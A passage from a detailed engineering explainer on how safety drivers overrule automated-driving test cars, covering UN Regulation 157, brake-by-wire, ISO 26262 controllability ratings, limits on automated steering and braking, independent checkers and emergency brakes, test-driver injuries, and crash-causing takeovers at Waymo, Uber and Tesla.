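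The regulation also prevents one form of mode confusion. When the system switches off, it must not automatically switch to another function that continuously steers or controls speed. It may only fade out its steering support to help the driver adjust. Emergency braking and other systems that act when a collision is imminent must stay on.

Regulation 157 sets no figure for the steering threshold. The manufacturer chooses a force and a duration and justifies them to the technical service, the body that tests the car for approval. The threshold must vary with several factors, including whether the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has their head turned toward the driving task.

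Adjusting the override force to the driver's attention eases the trade-off between accidental and delayed overrides. The car can respond to a light push from a driver who is watching the road and require more force from one who is not. But the override then depends on a camera. If glare blinds the camera, an alert driver may have to push harder than usual, so drivers should practice with the highest force threshold the car can apply.

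A draft UN steering rule required systems to limit steering torque so that the driver could still steer. In 2016 the carmakers' association OICA proposed objective thresholds for a safe override, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs (*Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions*, 2016). A fixed threshold is easier to test, but one that suits a small car may not suit a heavy truck.

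The Waymo crash would probably have ended differently under Regulation 157. If the driver's hands were off the wheel, his touch on the accelerator would have triggered a takeover request while the car kept steering. If his hands were resting on the wheel and the car registered that as holding it, the touch could still have switched the system off, because the pedal rule does not require the driver to be attentive.

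A separate rule might have triggered a warning before the driver slumped onto the accelerator. It requires the car to look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement. If the car can't confirm at least two signs within 30 seconds, it must sound a warning, followed by a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. A driver could still doze off and slump onto the pedal before the 30 seconds are up, so a test car should check that the driver is attentive before responding to the accelerator.

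### Rules that a test car should not copy

Some parts of Regulation 157 suit a finished system but could be dangerous in a prototype. The regulation allows the car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. It also allows the car to delay switching off during an emergency maneuver until the danger has passed.

In a production car, these rules can stop a startled driver from swerving into a vehicle in the next lane. But they depend on the car detecting its surroundings correctly. During a silent failure it doesn't, and the driver may be the only one who knows. If the ADS has missed a stopped truck ahead and falsely detected a car in the next lane, it could block the swerve that would have prevented the crash.

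A company could avoid this by letting the ADS warn against a steering input but not block it. To block steering, the car would need a separate detector with a much better record than the software under test. The driver's braking needs no such exception, because the larger-demand rule already keeps the driver from weakening an emergency stop.

### The newer UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the rules do not cover driver assistance, and an official expected them to take effect in January 2027. One version will become UN Regulation 185. The text was formally received on July 28, and countries were given six months to object (United Nations, 2026).

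According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the new rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. For overrides, this approach resembles the way Regulation 157 treats the steering threshold. A manufacturer can choose its own design but has to show why it is safe.

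AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article from a vehicle-security company, explains that a system that relies on a person to take over must check that the person is ready before transferring control, to prevent mode confusion. If the person isn't available or doesn't respond, the car must make a controlled stop. Under the same principle, the Waymo minivan's ADS would have kept driving after an accidental touch of the accelerator.

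The new regulation also takes into account where the driver is looking. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 amendment to a paragraph about gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal from the negotiations to amend the provision on when a car may ignore its controls.

In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting a car fall back to assisted driving when its ADS stops driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Regulation 157 prohibits an automatic change of this kind when the system it covers switches off. The fallback would avoid a sudden loss of steering support, but a driver could mistake it for full automation and stop watching the road.

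### From the pedal to the wheels

Even a well-designed override depends on the hardware that carries it out. In a conventional car, the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes, and a booster multiplies the force of the driver's foot. An ADS brakes through an electrically controlled pump or booster connected to the same system. If the computer freezes, the driver can still push the fluid with the pedal. If the booster fails too, the driver has to press much harder for the same braking.

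With brake-by-wire, the pedal sends an electrical signal to a computer, which controls the brakes. The computer can build pressure quickly and combine commands precisely, but the driver's override depends on sensors, software and a power supply, some of which may also serve the ADS. Some designs keep a backup hydraulic connection from the pedal to the brakes, which opens if the electronics fail.

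If the ADS and the driver's brake pedal share parts, a single fault can stop the ADS from braking and disable the pedal. For example, if an ADS failed dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and 1% of those failures came from a power fault that also disabled the pedal, even a perfect safety driver would be unable to brake in one failure per million miles. Separate power supplies and pedal sensors reduce this risk, but only if engineers test them by disconnecting parts on a closed track.

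Some vehicle rules already address this dependence. Amendments to a UN braking regulation listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require checks on the status of electronic brakes, independent energy reserves and warning devices. For steering, the Australian Government (2018) requires that the driver can still steer effectively if a non-mechanical component fails. A car with a mechanical steering column can meet that requirement more easily than one that steers entirely by wire.

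Koopman's recommendation to build the takeover controls to ISO 26262 is especially important for by-wire cars, because without a hydraulic backup, a software error in the override could leave the driver with a brake pedal that does nothing. With a hydraulic pedal, the driver may have to work against the ADS after such an error, but the brakes still respond.

Future test cars may have no brake pedal. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brake controls in vehicles built solely for automated driving (Vimal, 2026, *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles*). A person supervising such a car would have to stop it through a button or a radio link, without a hydraulic connection to the brakes as a backup.

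## Can the automation be limited so that a person always has time to overrule it?

An override helps only if the driver has time to use it. Engineers can provide that time by designing the car's limits around how long a person takes to respond.

Suppose a company measures its safety drivers and finds that 99% of them press the brake within 2.2 seconds of the point where the car should have begun to slow. These would be excellent drivers, since the average in the Level 2 experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected was 2.1 seconds. With the 0.3-second brake lag used earlier, the car has to give the driver a window (W) of 2.5 seconds. Rearranging the earlier formula for that window gives the hardest braking that the ADS may normally use:

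1/a_comfortable = 2W/v + 1/a_emergency

If an emergency stop brakes at 8 m/s², the ADS could brake at up to 2.0 m/s² at 30 mph and 2.7 m/s² at 45 mph. At 30 mph, it would start slowing 45 meters from a stopped truck, rather than 30 meters as in the earlier example.

### How ISO 26262 rates controllability

Carmakers already consider what a driver can cope with when they design cars. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for safety-critical electronics, defines controllability as the likelihood that a person can avoid harm once a fault has occurred. For each hazard, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how controllable the fault is. Together, these ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or how rigorous the design must be, from level A to level D.

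The idea goes back to DRIVE, a European research program of the early 1990s, as the vehicle-safety engineer Helen Monkhouse explains in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (2022). DRIVE had five categories, compared with four in ISO 26262.

| Class | Meaning | Drivers who can avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
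| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% |

The choice of class makes a large difference. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C1 leads to level B and C3 to level D.

Engineers often choose the class by judgment. In the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), Monkhouse recalls lively debates with colleagues about whether a driver would manage a given failure. She considers relying on judgment workable in an industry whose products changed slowly and whose controls stayed much the same for a century.

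Engineers can also test controllability with a sample of ordinary drivers. They cause the fault on a closed track or in a simulator, without telling the driver when, and count how many drivers meet a set criterion, such as staying in the lane. A common test uses 20 drivers and requires all of them to pass. At 95% confidence, that result shows only that at least 86% of drivers could cope, less than the 90% required for C2. Demonstrating 90% takes 29 passes in a row, and demonstrating the 99% required for C1 takes 299. A company with 50 safety drivers can properly surprise each of them only once, so it could not demonstrate C1 this way.

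The standard also has two gaps for test cars. It applies to vehicles in series production, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, so a prototype falls outside its scope. And it covers only malfunctions, which many engineers take to mean broken parts and software errors. When an ADS misjudges a pedestrian while every component works as designed, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies. It suggests using the same risk ratings.

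### Why the ratings fail when control is shared

Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the ratings: the driver is always in control of the car, the driver therefore knows what is happening around it, and a faulty system can safely switch itself off. Automation weakens all three. For example, a driver who needs lane-keeping assistance to stay in the lane may be distracted and therefore poorly prepared for the system to switch off.

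In *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) examined three systems of increasing capability. For each driving task, they asked who performs it, who monitors it, and who could notice it becoming dangerous.

Their example of adaptive cruise control shows how sharing a task can make it harder. When another car starts to cut in, a human driver sees the signs early and eases off. The cruise control may not react until the other car is well into the lane, and by then it may need to brake harder than it is allowed to. Suppose the other car is 15 meters ahead and the closing speed is 10 m/s (22 mph). Avoiding contact takes 3.3 m/s² of braking. If braking starts half a second later, it takes 5 m/s². If the system can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², the driver has to make up the difference, with less time than if the system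 had been off.

Monkhouse and colleagues also found that a standard list of driving tasks leaves out deciding when to use the automation and monitoring it. Both tasks depend on knowing what the system can do. They found that Audi sold a traffic-jam assistant on two models, but only the model with the richer set of sensors could follow a line of traffic around a stationary vehicle. A safety driver faces the same difficulty in knowing what the car can do whenever its software changes.

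This conceptual analysis has no measurements of drivers, so it explains why a controllability rating may be wrong but not by how much. The Volvo experiments give some idea of the size of the error. When the car did not brake for the obstacle, 72% of drivers avoided it, which would put the failure in class C3. Safety drivers may do better, but a company without data on its own drivers should assume C3.

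Old safety ratings can also carry over into a new car. Safe Autonomy's *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that automation can invalidate the assumptions behind a component's safety assessment. A supplier may have rated a steering part on the assumption that a driver would be holding the wheel when the part failed. If the test driver's hands are off the wheel, the company has to rate it again.

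### Limiting how hard the ADS can steer

Control authority is the largest steering, braking or acceleration command that the ADS may apply. A car 1.85 meters wide in the center of a 12-foot lane has about 0.9 meters of room on each side. If a steering fault pushes it sideways at a constant acceleration a, it reaches the edge of the lane after

t = √(2 × 0.9 / a)

At 3 m/s², that takes about 0.8 seconds. If the car limits the ADS to 1 m/s², it takes about 1.3 seconds.

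The driver has to act sooner than that, because the car is already moving sideways and needs room to stop drifting. If the driver steers back with a sideways acceleration b, the last moment to start is √(1.8 / (a(1 + a/b))). The table assumes that b is 3 m/s².

| Sideways acceleration from the fault | Car reaches the lane edge | Last moment to steer back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 0.8 s | 0.5 s |
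| 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.9 s | 1.8 s |

Limits for driver-assistance products are looser than a test car needs. Comma.ai's openpilot, open-source software that adds Level 2 driver assistance to production cars, follows two ISO standards that let the car move 1 meter sideways in 0.9 seconds, according to its *Safety* page. By the formula above, that corresponds to a steady sideways acceleration of 2.5 m/s².

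Even a limit of 1 m/s² gives the driver only about as much time as the attentive manual drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment needed, on average, to respond to a sudden hazard (1.23 seconds). A driver who is holding the wheel may respond faster, because a steering fault pulls on the hands, while a failure to brake gives no such cue. If the driver took 2.2 seconds to steer, as in the braking example, the limit would have to be about 0.33 m/s². At 45 mph, the car could then follow only curves with a radius of more than 1.2 kilometers. A steering limit therefore can't replace keeping both hands on the wheel.

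Limiting sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² already restricts where the car can drive. It would have to slow to 39 mph for a curve with a radius of 300 meters, and to 7 mph for a street corner with a radius of 10 meters. Engineers can avoid much of this restriction by also limiting how quickly the sideways acceleration builds up. If it can rise at no more than 2 m/s³, the car could corner at up to 3 m/s², and the driver would have 1.2 seconds to start steering back, the same as with the 1 m/s² limit.

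The limit on the steering angle has to be lower at higher speeds. An angle that produces 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 30 mph produces about 4.7 m/s² at 65 mph, because sideways acceleration rises with the square of speed.

### Limiting acceleration and braking

Carmakers have long based limits of this kind on what drivers can manage. In Monkhouse's example, an engine must not exceed the acceleration the driver demands by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than a second. A fault at that limit adds about 3 mph in that second and moves the car less than a meter farther. For an electric car with a motor in each wheel, engineers limited the difference in power between a pair of motors, based on studies of drivers' responses.

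Limiting the ADS's braking protects people in the cars behind. Suppose another car follows 1.5 seconds behind the test car at 45 mph, and its driver can brake at 8 m/s². If the test car brakes at 8 m/s² for a hazard that doesn't exist, the driver behind has 1.5 seconds to start braking and avoid a collision. If the ADS is limited to 3.5 m/s², that driver has 3.1 seconds.

A limit on braking also applies when the hazard is real. If a pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 mph and the brakes act at once, braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 11 meters. At 3.5 m/s², the car hits the pedestrian at 19 mph. Uber's limits on braking had this flaw, and its car had no other automatic system to brake harder. A company that limits the braking of unproven software therefore needs a separate emergency system that can brake fully.

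A limit on steering also rules out emergency swerves. At 45 mph, a car limited to 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration travels 40 meters in the 2 seconds it takes to move over 2 meters. An emergency stop takes 25 meters and a swerve at 5 m/s² would take only 18, so the limit sometimes prevents a swerve that would have avoided a crash when braking could not. The driver can still swerve that hard, because the limit applies only to the ADS.

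Giving up automated swerves is probably worthwhile in early testing. A wrongly planned swerve can take the car into oncoming traffic before the driver can correct it, while unnecessary braking at 3.5 m/s² usually leaves everyone time to respond.

### A simple checker between the software and the controls

If the main software enforces its own limits, one error can both produce a dangerous command and disable the limits. The limits therefore belong in a separate checker, a small program that runs on its own processor and checks every ADS command before the car carries it out.

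The checker compares each command with the limits for the current speed and reduces any that are too large. It can do this without interpreting the road. It also monitors the driver's controls and blocks all ADS commands when the driver brakes. Since the car may not do exactly what a command specifies, the checker should measure the car's actual motion too. Engine monitors already work this way, according to Monkhouse. They compare the driver's demand with an estimate of what the engine delivers, then limit the engine or shut it down if the two differ dangerously.

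openpilot uses the same arrangement. A small device called the panda sits between the driving computer and the car and decides whether commands may pass. comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that pressing the brake must always cancel that permission immediately. Because these protections don't depend on the neural network, developers can change the network without weakening them. A company that updates its test software every week would benefit from this too, since engineers could test a short, stable checker thoroughly and leave it alone.

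The checker also determines whether the driver or the automation has priority. Tellis explains in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* that six carmakers drew up safety principles under which a Level 2 system always gives priority to the driver's input, but a Level 4 system stays on if switching it off would be dangerous. A Level 4 prototype with a safety driver needs the Level 2 rule. If the checker enforces that rule, the company can leave the Level 4 logic in the software under test without that logic overruling the driver.

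A checker of this kind can only block excessive commands, so it doesn't help when the car fails to act. In comma.ai's model, doing nothing is always safe in a Level 2 car because the driver is responsible for acting. In Tempe, the ADS kept a nearly constant speed toward a pedestrian, so a checker would have had nothing to block.

### Keeping an independent emergency brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) covers part of that gap, because it can brake when the ADS and the driver both fail to. If the AEB fails to prevent a crash in a fraction k of the failures that the driver misses, the earlier formula becomes

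crash rate = f × m × k

Here f is still the ADS's failure rate and m is the driver's miss rate. In the earlier invented example, the improved car crashed once every 500,000 miles. An AEB system that prevented half of those crashes would reduce that to once every million miles. Getting the same gain from the driver alone would require halving m, and a driver, unlike an AEB system, can become less attentive after months without a failure.

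In the Volvo experiments, nobody hit the obstacle when the car braked by itself, compared with 28% of drivers when it did not. The comparison is rough because Volvo knew which obstacles the car would meet, and automatic emergency braking would not prevent every collision on ordinary streets.

The benefit also depends on the AEB's independence. The AEB should have its own sensors, processor and connection to the brakes, and the ADS should not be able to switch it off. Even then, fog or darkness can affect the AEB, the ADS and the driver at once, which makes k larger in the situations that the driver is likely to miss.

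Backup computers and brakes serve a different purpose, which is to stop the car when the main system breaks down. Waymo's vehicles have both, and Zoox's robotaxi has an independent emergency brake, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. These backups don't help if every computer works but none has detected a pedestrian.

Two systems that can both brake may also interfere with each other. Applying the larger braking demand resolves simple conflicts, and Uber's later work with Volvo showed that engineers can solve radar interference. Other conflicts need more care:

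- Braking and steering share the grip of the tires. If the tires can provide 8 m/s² in total, braking at 7 m/s² leaves only 3.9 m/s² for steering, so an AEB system that activates during a swerve can spoil it.
- Many production cars cancel emergency braking when the driver presses the accelerator firmly. If the ADS speeds up by imitating the pedal's signal, the AEB may mistake the ADS for the driver and stop braking.

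Each time the AEB correctly intervenes, it records a hazard that neither the ADS nor the driver dealt with in time. Engineers could use these records to estimate how often drivers miss failures.

### Choosing speeds and roads to fit the driver

Where a hazard can appear suddenly, the driver's response time sets a maximum speed. If the driver can first see the hazard at a distance D, and the whole delay before the brakes take hold is T, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

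v = a × (√(T² + 2D/a) − T)

where a is the emergency braking rate, here 8 m/s².

| Distance at which a hazard can appear | Maximum speed with a 1.5 s delay | Maximum speed with a 2.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m, such as a street lined with parked vans | 25 mph | 19 mph |
| 50 m | 42 mph | 33 mph |
| 100 m, with clear views to both sides | 67 mph | 55 mph |

A company could apply the table to each part of a route and have the checker enforce the resulting speeds. Where the permitted speed is far below the speed of other traffic, the company should choose another road, because a car doing 19 mph on a 35 mph street creates other hazards.

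A test car still needs to brake gently when its speed is limited. A driver who waits to see whether the car will slow for a stopped truck has less time to overrule it at low speed than at high speed, as the Tempe figures showed. To give that driver 2.5 seconds at 25 mph, the ADS would normally have to brake at no more than 1.7 m/s².

Production cars already use similar restrictions. Monkhouse describes air suspension that limits the car's speed if it fails at the wrong height, so that the driver can still handle the car. Cruise control often doesn't work below a minimum speed, partly to keep drivers from using it on roads where they would have too little time to react.

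### Testing the override by injecting faults

Engineers have to make the ADS misbehave to know that the limits and the override work. comma.ai added another layer of limits to the panda after injecting commands into cars to see how the cars responded. A company could run tests like these on a closed track before a vehicle first drives itself on a public road.

| Injected fault | What to check |
|---|---|
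| Full steering command at the highest permitted speed | Does the car stay in its lane if the driver steers back after 1.2 seconds? |
| Full acceleration while the driver brakes | Does the car stop as quickly as it does with the ADS off? |
| ADS computer freezes and repeats its last command | How soon does the checker stop accepting the command? |
| Power to the ADS fails | Do the pedal and steering wheel feel and work the same? |
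| The checker itself fails | Can any ADS command still reach the controls? |

Engineers can test the electronics far more often than they can test people. At one fault per second, a test bench can inject 30,000 faults in just over eight hours. If the override works every time, that is enough to confirm a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

The bench test does not measure whether a driver will use the override in time. To find out, the company has to repeat some of the faults with its own safety drivers, who should not know which drives will include one. Even a small sample can reveal a bad design. If three of 20 drivers leave the lane after a steering fault, the engineers should lower the limit.

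### Injuries from hard braking

Making a car quicker to brake can injure the people inside it. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, lists hard braking as a direct hazard to passengers even if the car hits nothing.

Sudden braking and swerving have injured test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, according to TechCrunch's analysis of workplace-injury data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. At least 24 such injuries occurred in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Transdev, which employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, most of them caused by aggressive braking, according to BGR. One unexplained braking event in Phoenix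 left a driver unable to work for more than 150 days.

In at least two other cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described repeated abrupt stops, some for road debris that didn't exist. Some stops followed what the company calls a "nogo" event, in which the self-driving system shuts down completely because of an internal problem. SlashGear reported that Zoox's drivers told TechCrunch the test cars, modified Toyota Highlanders, were still braking too hard in July 2026.

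Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the miles driven. Both points are reasonable, but the injury counts don't show how many of the stops were necessary or how many crashes they prevented. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that TechCrunch linked the rise in injuries to the growth in test miles. The risk per mile may therefore not have increased.

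Sudden stops endanger people outside the car too. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two reports that motorcycles had hit its vehicles from behind when the vehicles braked suddenly, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

The injuries show that adding an emergency brake also adds risk. Suppose the ADS and the AEB each miss 10% of real hazards and each brake needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and that their errors are independent. If either can stop the car hard, together they miss only 1% of hazards but brake needlessly twice every 10,000 miles. If the car brakes hard only when both detect a hazard, needless stops almost disappear, but it fails to brake hard for 19% of real hazards.

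A better design would brake hard only when there was good evidence of the need. The ADS could brake gently on its own, but hard braking would require input from the driver or the better-proven AEB. Some needless hard stops would remain, because the AEB also makes mistakes. After an internal fault such as a "nogo" event, the car should stop gently unless there is an obstacle ahead, because a hard stop on a clear road protects nobody and may hurt the driver.

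### What is left to the driver

The measures work best against sudden, violent errors. They do much less when the ADS makes an ordinary-looking maneuver at the wrong time.

| Failure | What the car can do | What the driver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden steering command | The checker limits it | Steer back within about a second |
| No braking for a pedestrian ahead | The AEB may stop or slow the car | Brake earlier than the AEB would |
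| Needless hard braking by the AEB | Little | Cancel it if a vehicle is close behind |
| Slow drift toward oncoming traffic | Little, if the steering stays within the limits | Notice the drift and steer |
| Driving through a red light | Nothing, until the AEB detects a collision ahead | See the light and brake |

comma.ai's *Limitations* page tells openpilot users that, despite the limits on its steering, they must be ready to correct it at all times, and that it may not steer around stopped vehicles, pedestrians or construction barriers. A slow drift is easier to correct than a sudden swerve, but also easier to miss, and some of the Volvo drivers did not correct one.

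Running a red light is even harder for a simple safety system to catch, because the car approaches at a legal speed, in its own lane and with nothing in front of it. If another car enters from the side, an automatic emergency braking system that looks mainly ahead may detect it too late. Until the company adds an independent system that can recognize traffic lights, preventing that crash depends on the driver noticing the light and braking before the intersection.

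## When does the driver's intervention make things worse?

A car that hands over control at a light press of the brake lets the driver stop a dangerous maneuver, but the driver may also interrupt a correct one by accident. Deliberate takeovers can do harm too, for example when the driver interrupts an ADS that was already avoiding a hazard, or steers away from one vehicle and into another.

Takeovers reduce crashes only if they prevent more than they cause. Fewer than one in 1,000 of Waymo's disengagements around Phoenix prevented a contact, according to its simulations. If one in 1,000 had caused a contact, the drivers would have caused more contacts than they prevented.

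### Interrupting a correct maneuver

In *Do you trust me?* (2023), researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford tested how often people interrupt a car that is avoiding an obstacle correctly. The 36 participants, aged 30 to 75, sat in a Ford Edge that appeared to drive itself, while an experimenter in the back seat steered with a second set of controls. Participants knew about the experimenter, but the researchers had told them that the second controls were there for safety and to support the automation.

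Participants first spent about two hours on public roads, switching between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The researchers told them that at Level 3 they didn't need to watch the road or keep their hands and feet near the controls. The car then drove around a test track at 45 mph, 2 seconds behind another vehicle. About 78 meters before a cardboard box in the lane, the car began either braking to a stop or swerving around it, at about 0.3 g (3 m/s²). The lead vehicle did the opposite, which revealed the box.

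The researchers lost the video of two participants and analyzed the other 34.

| What participants did | Car braked (16 people) | Car swerved (18 people) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked ahead just before the maneuver | 11 | 11 | 22 (65%) |
| Reached for the steering wheel | 6 | 5 | 11 (32%) |
| Interrupted the maneuver | 1 | 1 | 2 (6%) |

Most people looked toward the hazard once the car reacted. In the braking group, the share of time spent looking straight ahead rose from 54% to 83%. In the swerving group, the share spent looking through the right side of the windshield, toward the box, rose from 6% to 51%.

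Both people who interrupted the car had been looking ahead. Both pressed the brake and took the wheel. Nobody used the cancel button, though the training had emphasized the brake. One driver pressed the brake 2.3 seconds after the swerve began and followed much the same path as the automation would have. The other pressed it 3.0 seconds after the car started braking, then steered around the box. At a steady braking rate of 0.3 g, the car would already have slowed to about 25 mph with about 30 meters left, which was enough room to stop. The driver replaced a safe stop with a lane change, which was harmless because there was no traffic alongside.

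Two safe interventions are too few to show that interrupting a car is safe. The maneuvers were also gentle, and no other traffic complicated them.

Simulator experiments cited in the same paper produced more interventions and worse results. Becker and colleagues found that drivers intervened in 16% to 26% of critical braking maneuvers, and some of those interventions led to collisions. Karakaya and Bengler found that more than half of drivers intervened when an automated car was bringing itself to a safe state. Roche and colleagues ran two experiments that required drivers to take over during a critical maneuver. The drivers tended to brake too hard, change lanes unnecessarily, leave their lane or hit the obstacle.

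A safety driver would probably interrupt correct maneuvers more often than the Virginia participants did, because the job is to watch for mistakes. In Muslim and colleagues' simulator study, vehicle and human-behavior experts intervened in 21% of overtakes, all of which the car would have completed safely.

### Two takeovers that ended in a crash

In one of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded before the Tempe crash, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car, according to the NTSB. Uber's car was the striking vehicle in only one other case, when it hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane.

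The operator may still have made the right choice, since hitting a parked car is usually less dangerous than hitting an oncoming one. The NTSB does not say whether the ADS would have avoided both cars.

A Waymo crash on October 19, 2018, is a clearer example of a harmful takeover. According to California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), which Waymo filled in, the minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the middle of three lanes on El Camino Real in Mountain View. A car on its left began moving into its lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took over "out of an abundance of caution" and began moving into the right lane. A motorcyclist traveling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to pass the minivan. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to the hospital with injuries.

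Waymo confirmed in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that its driver had not seen the motorcyclist. It said that its software had been tracking both vehicles and had correctly predicted what they would do. In the company's simulation, the minivan slowed, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided a collision.

Waymo did not publish the details of that simulation, and the result favored its product. The result is still plausible, because slowing down would have kept the minivan out of the motorcyclist's lane. The driver could have slowed down too. At 21 mph, hard braking would have stopped the minivan in about 8 meters, including brake lag.

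In both cases, the driver steered into something. Steering is especially risky for a supervisor who has lost track of the traffic, and an earlier mirror check might not have helped the Waymo driver, because the motorcycle had been behind the minivan until moments before. Drivers should therefore learn to brake within their lane first and swerve only when braking won't be enough, although this would not always help against an oncoming car.

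Crash reports can't show how common harmful takeovers are. In the crashes that *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) examined, a collision immediately followed 68% of disengagements. Some of those takeovers may have caused the crash, while others came too late to prevent it. The reports also leave out successful takeovers, because no crash followed them.

### Replaying a takeover in simulation

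When engineers replay a takeover in simulation to judge whether it was needed, they have to estimate how other road users would have reacted if the driver had not taken over, which is harder than simulating the car's own motion.

Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo vehicle that begins to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. Its driver decides that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed, so the car behind doesn't slow. If engineers simulate what the Waymo vehicle would have done without the takeover, but replay the recorded path of the car behind, the two may collide. A real driver would probably have braked, so the engineers have to model that response.

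The result can depend on a fraction of a second. Suppose the test car would have braked from 30 mph to a stop at 4 m/s², and the driver of a car 10 meters behind, traveling at the same speed, can brake at 6 m/s².

| Assumed response time of the driver behind | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | No contact, with 4 meters to spare |
| 1.5 s | Contact at 8 mph |
| 2.0 s | Contact at 17 mph |

The test driver's takeover appears to have prevented a crash if the response takes longer than about 1.3 seconds, but looks unnecessary if the response is faster.

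Waymo's published results use models that give a single response to each situation. Suppose contact occurs if the driver takes longer than 1.3 seconds to respond, and one driver in five would take that long. In 1,000 such takeovers, a model with a fixed response time of 1.0 second would produce no contacts, while a model that reflected the range of drivers would produce about 200. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic models can capture this range, but they chose the simpler method for transparency.

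Engineers sometimes have to guess what state another driver was in. Late one night, a vehicle came toward a Waymo car in the wrong direction, and the test driver took over. In a simulation of what would have happened without the takeover, the Waymo car braked to a full stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The engineers had assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved in time, the takeover was unnecessary.

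The Phoenix data suggest that Waymo's drivers prevented more contacts than they caused. Simulations indicate that takeovers prevented 27 contacts and made two others less severe. The cars were involved in 20 actual contacts, including those two and one with nobody at the wheel. Harmful takeovers could therefore have caused at most 17, and probably caused far fewer, because in most of the 17 another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. The conclusion would change only if the simulations had greatly overestimated how many contacts the drivers prevented.

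The driver's judgment is a useful check on the simulation. After a takeover, Uber's tablet displayed two icons for 10 seconds so the driver could mark the event as potentially hazardous or merely unusual. If a driver marks a takeover as hazardous but the simulation shows no contact, engineers should examine both the driver's decision and the simulation.

### Taking over early or waiting

A company has to tell its drivers how much doubt justifies a takeover. If drivers take over whenever they are in doubt, they interrupt many correct maneuvers and engineers see less of what the software would have done, but waiting leaves drivers less time to intervene.

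In the earlier 30 mph example, the driver has 1.1 seconds available. If the company wants the driver to give the software another half second, only 0.6 seconds remain, which is less time than Google's test drivers took to respond to an alert.

Uber told its operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, so a system error or a misclassified object was not reason enough to take over. But a misclassification can lead to a collision, as it did in Tempe.

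Tesla reportedly went further with a group of test drivers called Project Rodeo. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarizes Business Insider's interviews with nine current and former drivers and three engineers, most of them anonymous. One team let the software handle the whole drive and stepped in only to prevent a collision. Supervisors told drivers when they had taken over too soon.

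A former engineer defended waiting to intervene, saying that if drivers take over too early, the team never gets to see why the car made its decision. Another compared it to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, since a child doesn't learn if the parent never lets go. The comparison leaves out the other people on the road, who could also be hurt if the car makes a mistake.

One former driver, John Bernal, said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. If this was the stop line at an intersection and the car was going 30 mph, it would have stopped about 15 meters past the line, allowing for brake lag. Another former driver recalled braking only when the car was within 3 feet of a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror. The trainer called the late reaction "perfect." A car heading straight for a cyclist at 10 mph covers 3 feet in 0.2 seconds, before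 brakes with a 0.3-second lag start to slow it.

None of the people interviewed had been in a crash involving Full Self-Driving, so drivers can sometimes manage with very little margin, but this leaves no room for tiredness or poor supervision. A former manager, Javier Medrano, has since sued Tesla, alleging that he alone supervised 38 Rodeo operators in Houston across three shifts, although the company's limit was 15 per manager. He says he was so exhausted when an operator called about a 2:05 a.m. collision that he gave wrong advice and later couldn't remember the call, according to The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston*. No court has tested these allegations, and Tesla has not publicly commented on them.

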